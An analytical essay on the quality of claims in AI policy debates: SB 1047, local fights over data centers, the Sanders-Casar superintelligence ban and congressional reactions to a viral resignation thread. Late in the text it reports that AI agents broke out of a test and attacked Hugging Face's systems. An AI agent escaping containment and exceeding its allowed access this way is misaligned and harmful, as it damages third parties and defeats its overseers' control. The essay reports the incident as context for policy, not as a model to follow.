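In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared how much flagged misinformation and other vaccine-skeptical stories reduced people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They combined experiments on the effects of headlines with data on how many Facebook users saw each story. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they drew only 0.3 percent of views of vaccine-related links in early 2021. The researchers estimated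 that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much overall. Many of these stories came from mainstream outlets. The most-viewed was a Chicago Tribune report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, which was true but didn't mention how rare such deaths were.

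## What reaches the policy debate

By the time a claim about AI reaches a legislature, it has usually passed through feeds, headlines and several retellings. Legislators can still check it, and claims about a bill are easier to check than forecasts because they can be compared with the bill's text. Three checks give a rough measure of a debate's quality: whether claims in bills, testimony and campaigns match their sources, whether opponents respond to what a proposal would actually do, and whether anyone revises a claim or a text after a correction. These checks have limits, because a debate can pass all three and still produce a bad law, and many political arguments are predictions that no text can confirm.

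### California's safety bill and the threat of jail

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model or more than $10 million modifying one. These companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that did over $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a safety plan, a yearly outside audit and a way to shut down models under their control. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

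Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim that under California's AI safety bill developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Earlier versions of the bill did require developers to submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains, so developers who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it.

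The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) came closer to the bill's text. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could mean jail for perjury. That is true for a developer who lies, but a16z's wording also seems to cover one who makes a mistake. *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* made a better argument, that developers would have to swear they had met duties nobody could define. For example, they had to provide "appropriate" protections against misuse, but leading researchers disagreed about what was appropriate. An honest misjudgment still isn't perjury, but a developer might reasonably fear an investigation even if a conviction was unlikely, and Brookings notes a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision.

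The table compares three of the opponents' claims with the bill. The second comes from a letter reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, and the third from Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford.

| Claim | Text before the last amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for not foreseeing misuse | Penalty of perjury, which requires a knowing lie | Civil liability for lying |
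| Developers must "guarantee" that nobody can misuse a model | "Reasonable assurance", which did "not mean full certainty" | "Reasonable care" |
| The kill switch would end open-source AI | One clause covered only copies the developer controls, while another had no such limit | Only models the developer controls |

Li had a point about the kill switch. Once a company lets anyone download a model, it can't shut down the copies, and one clause could be read as requiring it to. Her claim that "budding coders" would have to predict every possible use of their models was weaker, because the bill put no duties on anyone who spent less than the thresholds.

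Supporters' claims need checking too. They said the bill exempted startups, which is true of its direct duties. But many startups build on models that larger companies give away, and Brookings acknowledges that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. If large companies had stopped releasing models for that reason, those startups would have been affected. Brookings examines only the opponents' errors, and it attributes some of the confusion to real flaws in the bill. In the May version, for instance, the original developer stayed liable no matter how much someone else altered its model.

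Corrections changed the bill more than they changed the claims about it. Adding "controlled by a developer" to the kill switch clause was a good response to criticism because it removed a real ambiguity. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to welcome. Brookings thinks the new standard was legally clearer but less demanding on safety, and that the false claim about guarantees probably helped bring it about.

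The companies' main objections were predictions. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), and a16z (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment. Nobody could test either prediction, because Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That is nearly the opposite of the most widespread misreading, that the bill would cover startups, so judging by his stated reasons, that misreading didn't decide the outcome.

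### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

The results don't show which of these reasons persuaded voters, or whether anyone who worried about water had heard the claim that an email uses a bottle of water. A researcher would have to collect the campaigns' leaflets and advertisements and count how often that figure appeared. But there is good evidence that the campaigns didn't need the figure. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent of people worried about higher electricity rates, and in Quinnipiac's March poll, people who opposed a local data center named noise, electricity and water.

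Local opposition was also effective long before November. Lichtenberg reports that it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

Complaints about bills and noise don't depend on the disputed water figures, but a complaint about water may, depending on which water it refers to. By the American averages in Li and colleagues' paper on AI's water use, only about an eighth of the water evaporates at the data center, and the rest evaporates at power plants, often far away. A leaflet that used the total to describe the burden on a town's wells would overstate it almost eightfold. The site's peak demand on the hottest day would be the right kind of figure to use.

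The usual correction can also overlook local conditions. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Andy Masley estimates that the average person would need 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts to raise their water use or carbon emissions by 1 percent. He also complains that reporters quote millions of gallons without comparing them with anything. Both points are useful to someone who feels guilty about using ChatGPT, but a county board can't use either to determine whether its aquifer can supply a particular data center.

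On the industry's side, Build American AI announced a campaign for data centers that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message, that America should build what it needs to lead in AI "while protecting families, communities and the environment", contains almost no checkable claims. But the group responded to the complaint about bills. According to Axios, it praised Texas for making companies pay for their own infrastructure, even though the state had also paused new connections to its power grid. By the second check, responding to the complaint is better than dismissing opponents as misinformed.

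The most sweeping federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), relied on a different argument. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and it would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". A draft from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 letter requesting a six-month pause and cites a call by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence. In Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the sponsors said the aim was to ensure "the safety of humanity". A resident who supported the moratorium because of a noisy cooling plant would have been backing a bill its sponsors justified partly by the risk of losing control of AI.

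### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, so this bill does carry the threat of jail that opponents exaggerated in California.

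The sponsors overstated some of their case. Sanders said that "scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity". Many scientists do take the risk seriously, but the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at about 5 percent, and answers varied enormously. Sanders also wrote on X that the world needed "an immediate global PAUSE" and that he was introducing legislation "to do just that". But an American law can't pause work in China, and in their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise only to make international agreements a goal of American policy.

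Other people misdescribed the bill within hours. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, posted that "all AI development in the United States will be paused", but the pause covered only advanced systems. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced both this post and the one by Sanders, the bill's sponsor. By then, Curran's less accurate post had more views than Sanders's (309,000 to 111,000) but only a third as many reposts.

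Gary Marcus noticed that Sanders's post was milder than the proposal. He was comfortable with the post and could see arguments for a temporary pause, but he opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. "Unilateral" is slightly unfair, since the plan includes seeking agreements abroad. But he compared the post with the bill's summary and objected to the summary, as the second check requires of an opponent.

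The definition of superintelligence then seems to have changed. In the September 3 summary it included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". In the bill as Stan describes it, a system must beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks. The difference matters because by late 2026 someone could plausibly argue that existing AI matched people across a broad range of tasks. The second part of the definition, about a system able to disempower humanity, gained the word "destruction". Marcus's criticism and Jacob Coxon's viral resignation thread both came between the two versions. Either could have influenced the drafting, as could an ordinary review by Senate lawyers.

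The most specific criticism appeared in November in the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The article's argument follows.

1. The bill lists six "precursor" traits, meaning ones that might bring about superintelligence.
2. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them.
3. The first on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions.
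4. The sponsors' own press release stated that today's models can already do both.
5. Therefore the bill would outlaw AI that companies are using now.

This criticism uses the bill's words and the sponsors' description of the facts, so it passes the first two checks much more easily than the jail claim did in 2024. The fourth step is the weakest, because a court would apply the law and not the press release. "Automate" could mean doing all of AI research without people, which is much more than helping with it. The bill sets no number for "greatly accelerate." Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the extra speed came from using AI in research. AI's contribution alone would then have raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate. Judges could disagree about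 whether that counts as "greatly," so a developer might not know beforehand whether the work risked 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar want to stop work on the most powerful systems, so they may not mind if the bill covers some that already exist. But if Reason's reading of the text is correct, people who support the bill as a pause that ends when a regulator is ready are also supporting a ban on possessing the models it covers.

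Casar has since moved toward a narrower bill. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) was an important priority for the next Congress. The interview came out eight days before Reason's article, so the article can't have prompted his remarks. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, where, according to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once and is not defined.

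### Who changed position after September 8

Coxon posted his thread late on September 8, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and within days dozens of members of Congress had called for action. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, which it said "a decade of hearings" had failed to do. But politicians often cite a viral claim to support something they already wanted. To show that the thread changed a politician's mind, we would need a dated statement or draft from before September 8 that differs in substance from a later one.

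The three senators seem to be Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz mentioned their bill on television that week. According to the Reuters reporter Rozen, Thune said he had already spent "quite a while" on it by late July, so the senators probably began working together before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon. Other proposals also came earlier.

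| Politician | Before the thread | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Announced the superintelligence ban on September 3 | Introduced the ban on September 23 |
| Cruz | Said losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic" | Called AI's risks "scary as hell" and spoke of the bill with Thune and Klobuchar |
| Ted Lieu (House Democrat) | Had a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems | Promoted the same bill |
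| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 | Ordered faster implementation of an existing state law on AI oversight |

None of them reversed a position in September. Cruz comes closest, since Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* shows him stressing the danger of a Chinese victory, which is very different from the danger of uncontrolled AI. But a person can fear both, and his new remarks accompanied a bill already in progress. To his credit, he had also gone to the source, as AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030* quotes him as saying he "read that whole tweet thread".

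Newsom's order came two years after his veto, and much else happened in between besides one thread. California had also already passed the oversight law when he ordered officials to speed it up.

Timing also undermines a British example. Lichtenberg counts a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" AI among the responses to Coxon, but *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had reported on bills to ban superintelligence in both countries on September 8, hours before the thread appeared.

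Many lawmakers were reacting at least partly to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sanders referred to it when he announced his ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In the days after the thread, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about its agents' behavior, as several colleagues had in previous weeks. They asked about events that had happened, which OpenAI can confirm or deny.

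The thread probably did affect how many politicians spoke up. Rozen describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and it included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports that House Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress and that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Lieu had already suggested such a committee in private.

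It is less clear that the thread affected the Senate bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. By September 15, the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). That standard resembles the reasonable care SB 1047 would have required. A draft from August would show whether the idea was in the bill before Coxon resigned.

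### Polarization or overdue attention

Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money going to opposing AI camps has polarized the field. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers treat AI safety as something either to "lean into" or to push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her organization works on fairness and accountability, so she is advocating for the issues she thinks are being neglected. She made these comments before Coxon resigned and was talking about campaign money in general.

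Some of what followed fits her account. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Senator Bernie Moreno called comments by Anthropic's chief executive "panic-inducing" and his approach "alarmist". Neither senator's remarks help anyone decide what developers should be required to do.

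Some lawmakers also showed little interest in detail. Representative Greg Landsman told Axios that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the federal deficit, though the trouble over the word "precursor" suggests otherwise. An anonymous senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special AI committee because it would save staff from having to learn about the subject.

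The other reading is that the thread drew attention to a serious danger that Congress had neglected. Congress had passed very little on AI, and until September most public anger concerned jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. The Hugging Face attack had shown that AI agents could break out of a test and into another company's systems, and people who build AI had confirmed that they feared much worse. A legislator can ask how companies contain their agents without accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction, which the attack doesn't establish. Earlier debate did include some discussion of catastrophic risk, however. In June, when a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, a safety group complained that their plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption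 of state laws* (2026).

The extinction warnings divided both parties in September, so the debate looks less polarized along party lines than Hickok's account would predict. Cruz and Luna called for action alongside Sanders, while President Trump resisted regulation that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had requested. The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders' bill.

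There is also little sign that the warnings pushed present harms off the agenda in Congress. On September 11, the House had four working days left before the election. Its Republican leaders planned no broad AI bill for those days but scheduled a vote on a bill about data centers.
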